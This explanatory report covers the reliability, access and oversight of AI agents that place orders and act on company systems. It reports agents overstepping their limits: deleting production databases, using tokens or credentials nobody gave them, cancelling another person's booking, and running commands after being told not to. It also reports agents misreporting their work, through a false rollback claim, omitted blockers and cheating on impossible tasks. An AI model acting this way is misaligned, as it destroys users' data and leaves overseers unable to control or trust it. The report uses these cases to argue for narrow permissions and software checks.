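When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and panicked. This account, which news reports repeated widely, is poor evidence of what happened, because a model answers such a question with plausible text and has no inner record of its motives. The log of commands is better evidence. Most of the details come from one user's posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test and live databases.

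The false statement about the rollback could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because recoverable data would have stayed lost if Lemkin had accepted it. A planner who asks an agent whether a wrong order can still be cancelled could also get a false answer, and should check the purchasing software or ask the supplier.

### How often models guess

The research firm Artificial Analysis measures how readily models guess. Its hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly, including those it answers partially or not at all. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. The lowest rate in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test's current results page, is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort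 and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model with a higher rate doesn't necessarily give more false answers. Suppose one model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 25, while another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 25% of the other 60. Each gives about 15 false answers, although the first has more than twice the hallucination rate. GPT-6.2 Astra answers the second-largest share of questions correctly, after Claude Fable 5.2. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8%, but would be a poor choice for tasks that require broad knowledge.

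Models probably guess partly because many tests give no credit for admitting ignorance and don't penalize wrong answers, so guessing can only raise the score. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that subtracts wrong answers.

A purchasing agent has less need to recall facts because it can look them up, but it must first recognise that it needs to. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, similarly notes that web search helps only if the model knows what to search for. An agent that has already written "delivery takes five days" into its plan has little reason to open the inbox and find that it now takes nine. The hallucination rate is a reasonable warning sign that an agent may assume facts instead of checking them, but it does not predict how often the agent will invent a supplier number. To measure that, a buyer would need to remove records from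 a copy of the database and watch what the agent does.

An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) is not much reassured by the otherwise steady results, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve.

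Such an omission can mislead the reader even if every sentence in the report is true. Suppose the toner company's forecasting program crashes, and the agent uses last month's figure of 40 cartridges a day instead. It reports that it has ordered 580 cartridges to cover demand of 40 a day. The buyer can't tell from this report that the forecast failed. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A company could also have its software attach a list of failed tool calls to every report, so that readers don't have to rely on the model to mention them.

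### Changed formats, wrong units and silent errors

Tools can mislead an agent even when the model invents nothing. Suppose the warehouse software changes overnight and begins to report stock in boxes of ten instead of single cartridges, so 220 cartridges now appear as 22. If the update also renames the field, an ordinary program will probably crash, and someone will fix it quickly. A language model can usually work out what the new field means. This is useful, but if the model still reads the 22 as single cartridges, it will place an emergency order for a product the company has plenty of.

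Agents can also get units wrong when they enter values. For example, an agent that decides on 480 cartridges might enter 480 in a field that counts boxes of ten, so the supplier receives an order for 4,800. Dates can be ambiguous too, since 03/04 means 4 March in the United States and 3 April in Britain. A check that looks only for a number or a date would accept all these values.

Silent errors are harder still, because the tool reports success but returns nothing useful. An empty list of open orders can mean that there are none, that the search used the wrong item number, or that the database was briefly unavailable. An agent that wrongly assumes there are none will order stock that is already on its way. In Amar's factory simulation, the software around the model had a similar fault and recorded failed calls as orders of zero.

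Even agents built on recent models handle such failures badly. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing an order, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. A task passed only if the database ended up in the right state with no unwanted changes. On average, 80% of failed attempts fell into a category they call tool usage, in which the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. For Claude Opus 5, the share was 96%. In another 10% on average, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success.

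Opus 5 had the highest overall success rate and made few mistakes unrelated to tools, so tool problems account for most of the mistakes it did make. Its high figure therefore doesn't mean that it uses tools worse than other models. The categories describe what the researchers could observe in each run, which may differ from the underlying cause.

In the experiment by Pysklo and colleagues, runs in which the agent looked up the correct value after an error tended to score higher than runs in which it repeated the same call. Part of this difference may arise because harder tasks produce more repeated failures. Even so, a rejected supplier number will still be wrong on the second try, so the agent should look up the correct one.

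### A timeout that orders twice

Repeating a call can do harm if the first call worked. Suppose the toner agent sends the order for 480 cartridges to its usual supplier. The purchasing software places the order, but the network fails before the confirmation comes back. After 30 seconds, the company's program reports a timeout to the agent. The agent can't tell whether the order never arrived or the confirmation got lost. If it sends the order again, the company buys 960 cartridges and has an extra $24,000 of stock, or 12 days' sales.

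Checking for an existing order before trying again helps, but it isn't fully safe, because the first order may still be in a queue and not yet visible. Software engineers have a more dependable remedy, a unique request number that they call an idempotency key. It works like this:

1. Before the first attempt, the company's program creates a number for this order and stores it.
2. The purchasing software places the order and saves the number together with the result. The confirmation gets lost.
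3. The program sends the order again with the same number.
4. The purchasing software finds the number in its records, places no new order and returns the original confirmation.

The program should create the number, not the language model. If the model writes a new number when it retries an order, the purchasing software treats the retry as a second order. The purchasing software should also reject a repeated number if the quantity has changed. Otherwise, an agent that raises its order from 480 to 500 may receive the confirmation for 480 and treat it as confirmation of the new order.

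The number prevents duplicate orders when the same request is sent twice, but not when the agent makes the same decision twice. If the agent restarts, rereads the original low-stock alert and decides again to buy toner, its program will normally issue a new number. Using the same number whenever the agent acts on the same alert prevents the duplicate, as long as each alert needs only one order from each supplier.

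### The arithmetic of repeated success

If an agent that places orders every day gets each one right 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting eight in a row right. The same arithmetic applies to the steps within one task. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, all 50 will succeed in 61% of runs (0.99⁵⁰). For 95% of runs to finish without an error, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

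Researchers measure this by running the same task several times. A widely used test, tau-bench, has an agent act as a customer service worker for a shop or an airline. *CAST* (2026) describes the shop version as 115 tasks with 15 tools, seven of which change records. A program plays the customer, the agent must follow a written policy on matters such as returns, and each test starts from the same database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends tau-bench for reliability research partly because its explicit rules make violations measurable. The third version added banking tasks and spoken conversations, according to *SEATauBench* (2026).

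Two measures with confusingly similar names come out of such tests. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats them as an upper and a lower bound on performance. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, researchers estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes:

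pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, for example, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. The published figure is the average over all tasks. Pass^k is the relevant measure for ordering stock, because a company can't place an order five times and keep the best one.

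*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that when tau-bench introduced the measure in 2024, GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks on one attempt but only 25% on all eight. *E-Bench* (2026) and the test by Li and colleagues use newer models and also check the final state of the records. The table compares the measured results with those expected if the attempts were independent.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Attempts | All succeed, if independent | All succeed, measured |
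|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, shop | GPT-4o | 61% | 8 | 2% | 25% |
| *E-Bench* | Kimi-K3 | 74% | 3 | 40% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20 | 0.03% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 20 | under 0.01% | 17.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 20 | under 0.01% | 10.9% |

The simple formula gives far too low a success rate here because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always completes 90 of 100 tasks and never completes the other ten, its success rate is 90% both for one attempt and for eight in a row, but the formula gives 43% for eight. The formula would be right only if the agent had the same 90% chance on every task.

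Consistency across attempts matters when choosing a model. Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine percentage points on a single attempt, but completes nearly three times as many tasks on all 20 attempts. On the tasks it didn't complete every time, Opus 5 succeeded in about 36% of attempts. Kimi-K3 succeeded in about 48% of attempts on the tasks it completed inconsistently, but those made up 82% of the test. A company can find out which tasks an agent always completes and give it only those, but this would rule out most of the test's tasks for Kimi-K3.

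A newer model isn't always safer. GPT-6 Astra completed 58.3% of the tasks on one attempt, compared with 65.4% for the older GPT-5.4. Results also vary by type of work. Opus 5 scored 81% on shop tasks and 50% on travel bookings.

In daily use, shared causes also make orders for different products fail together. Suppose an agent places eight orders a day and gets 90% of them right. If its mistakes are independent, most days will have at least one. If they all come from a stock feed that fails one day in ten, nine days will be perfect and on the tenth all eight orders will be wrong. The average error rate is the same, but when the errors all fall on one day, that day is much worse and the company is much more likely to notice the problem.

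The fifty-step calculation also leaves out two effects. An agent can notice and correct a mistake, so one failed step need not ruin the run, and the true figure may be higher than 61%. But later steps may be less reliable than earlier ones, because the agent is working from more old text, some of it out of date. A company has to measure whole runs to learn which effect is stronger, because it can't tell from the success rate of single steps.

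### Reading back, checking inputs and stopping

The most useful check after an action is to read the record back. After an agent reports placing an order, ordinary software retrieves the order from the purchasing system and compares the item, supplier, quantity, price and date with the request. If the agent never sent the order, the software finds no record. Software should do the comparison because an agent can misread the record.

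Pysklo and colleagues' software goes further by copying the whole database before and after each task and treating every unexpected change as a failure. It would also catch an agent that ordered the toner correctly but changed the target stock level. In a working company, other people and programs change records all the time, so the comparison would have to cover only changes made through the agent's account. A more basic limit of reading back is that it can't detect a mistaken request. If the agent asked for 480 boxes when it needed 480 cartridges, the record will still match the request.

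Catching that mistake requires a check before execution. Software can confirm that the item number exists, the supplier sells the item, the unit is right and the quantity is within the usual range. It can also reject an order if the agent last read the stock level more than, say, 15 minutes ago. *StateMirror* applies the idea to coding agents by testing a proposed call's assumptions against the actual environment and returning a specific warning for each false one. These warnings are more helpful than a bare refusal because they indicate what the agent needs to look up.

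Such checks work best where the facts have a fixed structure. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* notes that methods from programming don't transfer easily to fields without that structure. The toner company's software can easily verify a supplier number, but not that an email announced nine-day deliveries. Requiring the agent to submit the sentence it relied on would partly solve this, because the software could search for that sentence in the original message. This would catch an invented email, but not a misunderstanding of a real one.

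An agent should stop when data are missing, but models do not do this reliably. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents analytical tasks in which the right decision is to go ahead, divert to another course or stop. Of the 13 agents that attempted each task three times, 11 got no "divert" task right on all three attempts. The best, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so on 11% of them. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra was consistent, getting each one right either every time or never, while the smaller GLM 5.3 Flash changed its answer from one attempt to the next.

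A company therefore shouldn't rely on an instruction to stop. It can make "unknown" a valid entry in every field of the ordering tool, so that the model doesn't have to invent a value, and have the software halt any order with that entry. The software can also halt the order when a required lookup has failed, whatever the agent writes. However, an order halted on a Friday evening may leave the shelf empty by Monday. For a routine item like toner, the software could place the fixed rule's order in the meantime, as long as the rule doesn't need the missing figures.

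## What happens when an agent has more access than its task needs?

An agent that acts on a false assumption can do only as much damage as its access allows. The Replit agent could delete live records because it was connected to the live database. In two later incidents, agents also had access that their tasks didn't require. At PocketOS, a small software company, an agent found and used an access token that nobody had given it. At Amazon Web Services, an agent worked for an engineer whose permissions were broader than the company had expected.

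### PocketOS: one token, one request

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that those firms relied on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the details come from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post on X. Crane describes these steps:

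1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a login credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
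4. It sent Railway a single delete request with the token. Railway's software asked for no confirmation.
5. The production database and its backups were on the same volume, so both disappeared. The deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the deletion took effect immediately. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it.

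The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so all reservations and accounts created in those three months were missing. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still paying for the software although their accounts were missing from the restored database.

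Reports differ on whether PocketOS recovered the missing data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists "significant data loss". Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, also describes a recovery from the old backup that left gaps. But Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all of it back. Most likely, PocketOS ran on the old backup over the weekend and received the newer data afterwards.

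Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, but these didn't help the rental firms on Saturday because nobody had yet used them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. A Railway employee told Chandler that a support engineer had thought someone was already handling the case. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the restoration took less than an hour once Railway's chief executive stepped in.

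Crane blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, and blames Railway even more, for accepting the deletion without confirmation and for issuing tokens that allow any operation. Railway's employee described a "rogue customer AI" that someone had granted a token with full permissions. "Granted" is misleading, since in both companies' accounts the agent found the token by itself. Abdelwahab more candidly concedes that Railway offered narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or project, but did not make it obvious which token to choose. Crane also wants tokens restricted by operation, so that a token made for managing web domains can't delete storage. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

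PocketOS was also partly responsible. It left the token in a file that the agent could read, and its newest backup outside Railway's volume was three months old. Crane writes that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

### Kiro at Amazon Web Services

The second incident happened in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It became public in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported it, citing four people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. The four people said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve issues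 without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) quotes a further reply in which the company said the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

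The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The dispute was therefore at least partly about which division had the outage.

The Financial Times' and Amazon's accounts of the December outage conflict less than the tone of Amazon's rebuttal suggests. Amazon explained why the agent, Kiro, was able to delete the environment, but did not deny the Financial Times' report that Kiro had chosen to do so. Amazon also called the interruption brief without giving its length. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of crediting AI when things go well and blaming its engineers when they don't.

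An engineer asked for a small change would probably not have started by deleting the whole environment, although Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have. Amazon also told CRN (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*) that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default. If so, either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had switched the request off. These two possibilities call for different remedies, and Amazon's public statements don't establish which one happened.

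Restricting an agent's access wouldn't prevent every such outage. In a separate incident in Amazon's retail business, which the company described in March, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer made the change, so the tool needed no access to the affected system. Amazon said its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have.

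### The missing barriers

| Barrier | PocketOS | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permission | A token for web domains could also delete storage | The engineer's permissions were broader than expected |
| Confirmation at the receiving system | None; the request took effect at once | None reported; Kiro itself asks by default |
| Separate backup | Off-site copies existed, but Railway took days to use them | No reports of lost data |
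| Second reviewer | None | Not required; Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access |

A narrower token would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, while a 48-hour delay would have let someone reverse it. A separate backup limits how much data a company loses, but customers still have to wait for the recovery. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface that the agent used.

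Similar accidents have happened with other setups. Chandler describes how a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, while trying to clean up duplicates it had created by mistake. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, added more backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection, but did not change the agent. Such accidents have continued with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and that backups saved only part of the data.

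### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

An instruction such as "never delete anything without asking" is text that the model reads along with the task, the files and the error messages. It makes a deletion less likely, but the model still chooses the next action. By contrast, the system that receives the request checks permissions after the model has chosen, so if the agent's access token doesn't allow it to delete storage, the request fails regardless of the agent's reasoning.

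Before releasing Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic gave it coding tasks that were impossible to solve, so it could either admit this or cheat. It cheated in 50% of cases with minimal instructions and in 23% when told explicitly not to. These percentages don't carry over to ordinary work, because the tasks were designed to tempt the model and cheating on a test isn't the same as deleting a database. But even if an instruction cuts the chance of an unwanted deletion from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 10,000, a company that runs 200 tasks a day will still see one about every 50 days.

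Instructions also have gaps. The rule that the agent at PocketOS quoted afterwards forbids destructive "git commands", which change the recorded history of a program's code. Deleting storage at a hosting company isn't a git command. A sensible reader would see that the rule's purpose extends to storage, but a company can't count on a model to do so. An agent can disobey even a direct order. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands.

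Anthropic had already seen Opus 4.6 use other people's credentials. According to Anthropic's safety report on the model, Opus 4.6 had to submit a code change on GitHub, a site for sharing code, during internal trials but was not logged in. It searched for a token, found one it knew belonged to another user, and used it. In another case, it used an internal setting despite a warning in the setting's name that anyone who used it for something else would be fired. Anthropic found that better instructions reduced some of this behavior in coding and changed its own coding agent to include them, but PocketOS was using Cursor. Anthropic also found Opus 4.6 more cautious than its predecessor in tests that included deleting data volumes, which could reasonably have reassured a company, but the model still deleted a volume at PocketOS.

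Limiting an agent's tools doesn't always limit its access. A company may list the tools it gave an agent and conclude that the agent can't delete anything, when a token in an old file lets it do so. The agent at PocketOS bypassed the safer routes by sending a request directly, and another agent could do the same if it found a powerful enough token. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which offers only a fixed set of tools, but is too optimistic in writing that an agent therefore can't go rogue.

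### What the confession is worth

When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record, in writing". Futurism points out that his account isn't wholly reliable because it relies heavily on this self-diagnosis.

The log records which request the agent sent, but not why, and the confession is no better evidence of the reason than the Replit agent's explanation was. Someone who has just lost a database is likely to ask an accusing question, and an apology that lists broken rules is a likely reply. The guess about staging may well be what went wrong. Giving the same log and question to a fresh copy of the model, which took no part in the deletion, would test how much the confession adds. If the copy also confessed in the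 first person, Crane would learn little from the original confession that wasn't already in the log. Any reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, though it can also be incomplete.

Taking the agent's confession of carelessness at face value can also lead to the wrong fix. The obvious one is a stricter instruction to check before deleting, but that would leave the token in the file.

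### Cancelled orders, supplier records and payments

In a planning system, the comparable mistakes are cancelling an order, changing a supplier's record or releasing a payment. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) describes a case similar to cancelling an order. Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer, asked an AI assistant whether it could move him up from fourth place on a gym waiting list. The agent cancelled the reservation of the person at the top without being told to, and Bird moved up to third.

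The security firm Aikido rebuilt the situation with an invented gym and ran it ten times with Opus 4.6. In two runs, the agent cancelled another member's reservation, because the booking system did not check whose reservation it was. In nine runs, it booked further ahead than the rules allowed, because only the website enforced the limit and the agent could send requests without it. Aikido tested one version of one assistant with the model's extended reasoning switched off, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, a purchasing system that did not check whose order was being cancelled would let an agent cancel another department's order to get its own delivered sooner.

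Backups are less useful against such mistakes than they were at PocketOS. If the toner agent cancels the order for 480 cartridges, the company can restore the record of the order, but the supplier may already have sold the cartridges to someone else. Restoring the record would then make things worse, because it would show 480 cartridges on order that will never arrive. Backups also can't recover a payment that has left the company's bank account.

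A changed supplier record can go unnoticed for longer. Suppose a payment to the usual supplier fails, and the agent finds an email with new bank details and copies them into the record. If the email is fraudulent, later payments will also go to the fraudster, even those a person approves, because the approver sees a familiar supplier and a correct amount.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical attack on a procurement agent. To save effort, a company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because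 every action is recorded under the agent's name. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without permission gets a trusted program to act for them.

The agencies recommend giving each agent only the access its task needs, and separating agents that read from agents that act. The toner agent has to read the purchasing inbox to learn that deliveries are late, but it doesn't need to edit supplier records. Even read access can allow more than it appears to, as the token at PocketOS showed. If someone has saved the payment system's password in a shared spreadsheet, an agent that can open the spreadsheet may be able to release payments.

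## Which decisions need a person's approval, and which limits can software enforce?

An agent with narrow access can still place a bad order if placing orders is its job, so the company has to choose which orders a person must approve and which limits software enforces automatically. The choice depends mostly on how much a mistake could cost, whether anyone could undo it, whether the situation is new, and whether someone would notice the mistake before it did harm.

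### Loss, reversibility, novelty and warning

The possible loss from an ordering mistake can be very different from the price of the order. A missing $40 spare part can stop a production line for a day, while the toner company would sell $4,000 of surplus cartridges within two days.

Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever made the change must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A wrong stock count can meet all three, but a purchase order fails the third as soon as the supplier reads it. Cancelling the order may still limit the loss.

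People also disagree about particular cases. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes by how far someone could undo their effects. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft classification, and 67 put the tool in a harder-to-undo class. Part of the disagreement was about whether outsiders would see a change. A company that draws up its own list should expect similar disagreements.

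An agent's results on routine orders are a poor predictor of how it will handle its first order from a new supplier, so a new situation is a reason to involve a person. This reason is weaker when someone would notice a mistake in time to correct it. If an agent puts the wrong person on Saturday's roster and publishes it on Tuesday, that person will probably object before the weekend. But if the agent assumes the wrong delivery time for an order, nobody may notice until the shelf is empty.

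The software company Dayos applied similar tests to its own IT support, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sells this kind of agent and the account gives no error rates, so the example illustrates how to sort decisions but doesn't establish that Dayos sorted them well.

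### What a review is worth

A simple rule expresses these tests in money. A person should review a decision when

chance of error × loss × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of the review and the delay

If an agent gets 2% of its orders wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes, reviewing an order that could lose $200 saves an average of 0.02 × $200 × 0.6 = $2.40, and reviewing one that could lose $40,000 saves $480. A $6 review pays for itself when the possible loss exceeds $500. These figures are illustrative, as are those in the table.

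| Decision | Chance of error | Loss | Chance of catching it | Average saving | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reorder | 2% | $200 | 60% | $2.40 | $6 |
| Large order | 2% | $40,000 | 60% | $480 | $6 |
| First order from a new supplier | 10% | $2,000 | 60% | $120 | $20 |
| New bank details for a supplier | 1% | $40,000 | 5% | $20 | $25 |

In the last row, the check is poor because a person reading the request can't tell a fraudulent account number from any other. That isn't a reason to let new bank details through. A phone call to the supplier would save $360 on average if it caught 90% of frauds.

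Quality inspectors have used a similar rule for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes the statistician W. Edwards Deming's version. A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the damage later, and otherwise inspect none. In one of Deming's examples, a department store spends $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, so checking saves money if more than one transaction in 2,000 is wrong. In another, a television maker wasted $17.76 per set by testing every circuit when almost none were defective.

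Deming's version assumes that inspection finds every defect and that the defect rate is stable. But a new model or a reworded instruction can suddenly change an agent's error rate. Even where the rule favours no review, the company needs to check enough orders to tell whether the rate has changed.

The average error rate also doesn't show which orders are doubtful. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions about hospital records. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To raise reliability to 76%, clinicians would have had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's wrong answers were presumably easier to pick out, perhaps because it stated lower confidence in them. Even at 76%, about one answer in four would still be wrong.

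*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a cruder rule that doesn't require an estimate of the loss. The agent asks a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set limit. This rule is easier to program, but because any one condition is enough, the agent has to ask a person even about a $15 purchase that the company can't return.

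### The cost of waiting

The delay is the easiest part of the rule to underestimate. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from the mathematics of queues to people who check AI output:

average wait = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × t

Here b is the share of time the reviewer is busy, t is the average time per review, and v measures how much that time varies. With five-minute reviews and v = 1, an order waits 5 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy half the time. At 90% the average wait is 45 minutes, and at 95% it is 95 minutes. A new approval requirement can therefore delay every other order in the queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, overloaded reviewers do best by checking less, which lowers the catch rate when the queue is longest.

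Several agents may need the same person's attention at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) recommends managing their questions centrally and penalizing each question according to the attention it uses, so that agents search more themselves and ask fewer questions when the person is busy. This advice is based on a model in which agents never act on a guess, which makes asking less look safer than it is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests a maximum workload per reviewer, above which the company must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

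### One mistake in three hundred orders

The rule fails when a company applies it to each order separately and one mistake affects many orders. If the stock feed breaks one night and shows every shelf as empty, the agent might place 300 orders of $200 each for products the company doesn't need and can't return. The company loses $60,000, and nobody reviews the orders because each is below $500, the amount at which a review is worth its cost.

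The calculation changes if it includes all the losses that a correction would prevent. Say the feed breaks on one night in 1,000, and the software holds each night's orders until a reviewer has checked the first. If the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching the problem, that one review saves an average of 0.001 × $60,000 × 0.6 = $36, six times its cost. Companies should therefore apply the rule to groups of orders that could all go wrong for the same reason, such as an error in a shared stock feed or price list, although they won't foresee every such reason.

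A cumulative cap works even if nobody foresaw why the agent would overspend. If the agent normally spends $2,000 a day and software stops it at $4,000, the faulty run ends after 20 orders and loses at most $4,000. The cap has to count each order when the agent places it, since invoices may arrive weeks later. A daily cap alone isn't enough, because an agent that wastes $1,500 a day on top of its normal spending stays below $4,000 but loses $45,000 in 30 days. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, combines daily, weekly and monthly limits over rolling windows, which prevent an agent from spending one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after.

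Sellers can also overcharge agents in small amounts. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, and nine models fell for a seller's trap at least once. Repeat charges and quotes above the list price made up 79% of these cases. A spending cap limits the total loss, but software could prevent much of it by comparing each charge with the price list and earlier payments.

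A spending cap can fail when several agents share it. If two agents both read that $1,000 remains, each can spend $900. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, prevents this by deducting any money an agent passes to another from the first agent's budget. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by passing on a negative amount. The developers fixed the fault, but it shows why a company should test its limits as carefully as its agents. Spending caps also can't stop an agent from spending the usual amount on the wrong goods.

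### Where a person can step in

A person can approve the goal and the limits before the agent starts. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, does this for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept, and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. This one decision covers the whole month and catches a wrong goal or an overly broad mandate, but it misses mistakes within the limits. For example, a ceiling on the total would not catch a run that swapped two employees' salaries.

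At an approval gate, the software holds an action until a person agrees. IMDA recommends gates for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes ones, such as changes to sensitive data
- irreversible ones, such as payments and deletions
- unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- any that users choose for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount

An approval request should be short and make the risk clear. For a complex plan, the reviewer may need to edit the proposal, and for a high-risk action, the company can require a written reason. IMDA also advises companies to track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate can mean that reviewers approve requests without checking them properly, or that the agent's proposals are good. Where possible, software should enforce the approval requirement.

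Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, introduced a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The revised framework collects those companies' practices but includes no tests of which checkpoints reduce harm.

A gate works best against a single large mistake that is visible in the request. A gate would probably have let through the order for 420 cartridges from the late supplier, because the delay didn't appear anywhere in the order. Gates also produce a lot of questions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to reduce them. Software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a safe list, and sends only the rest to a person.

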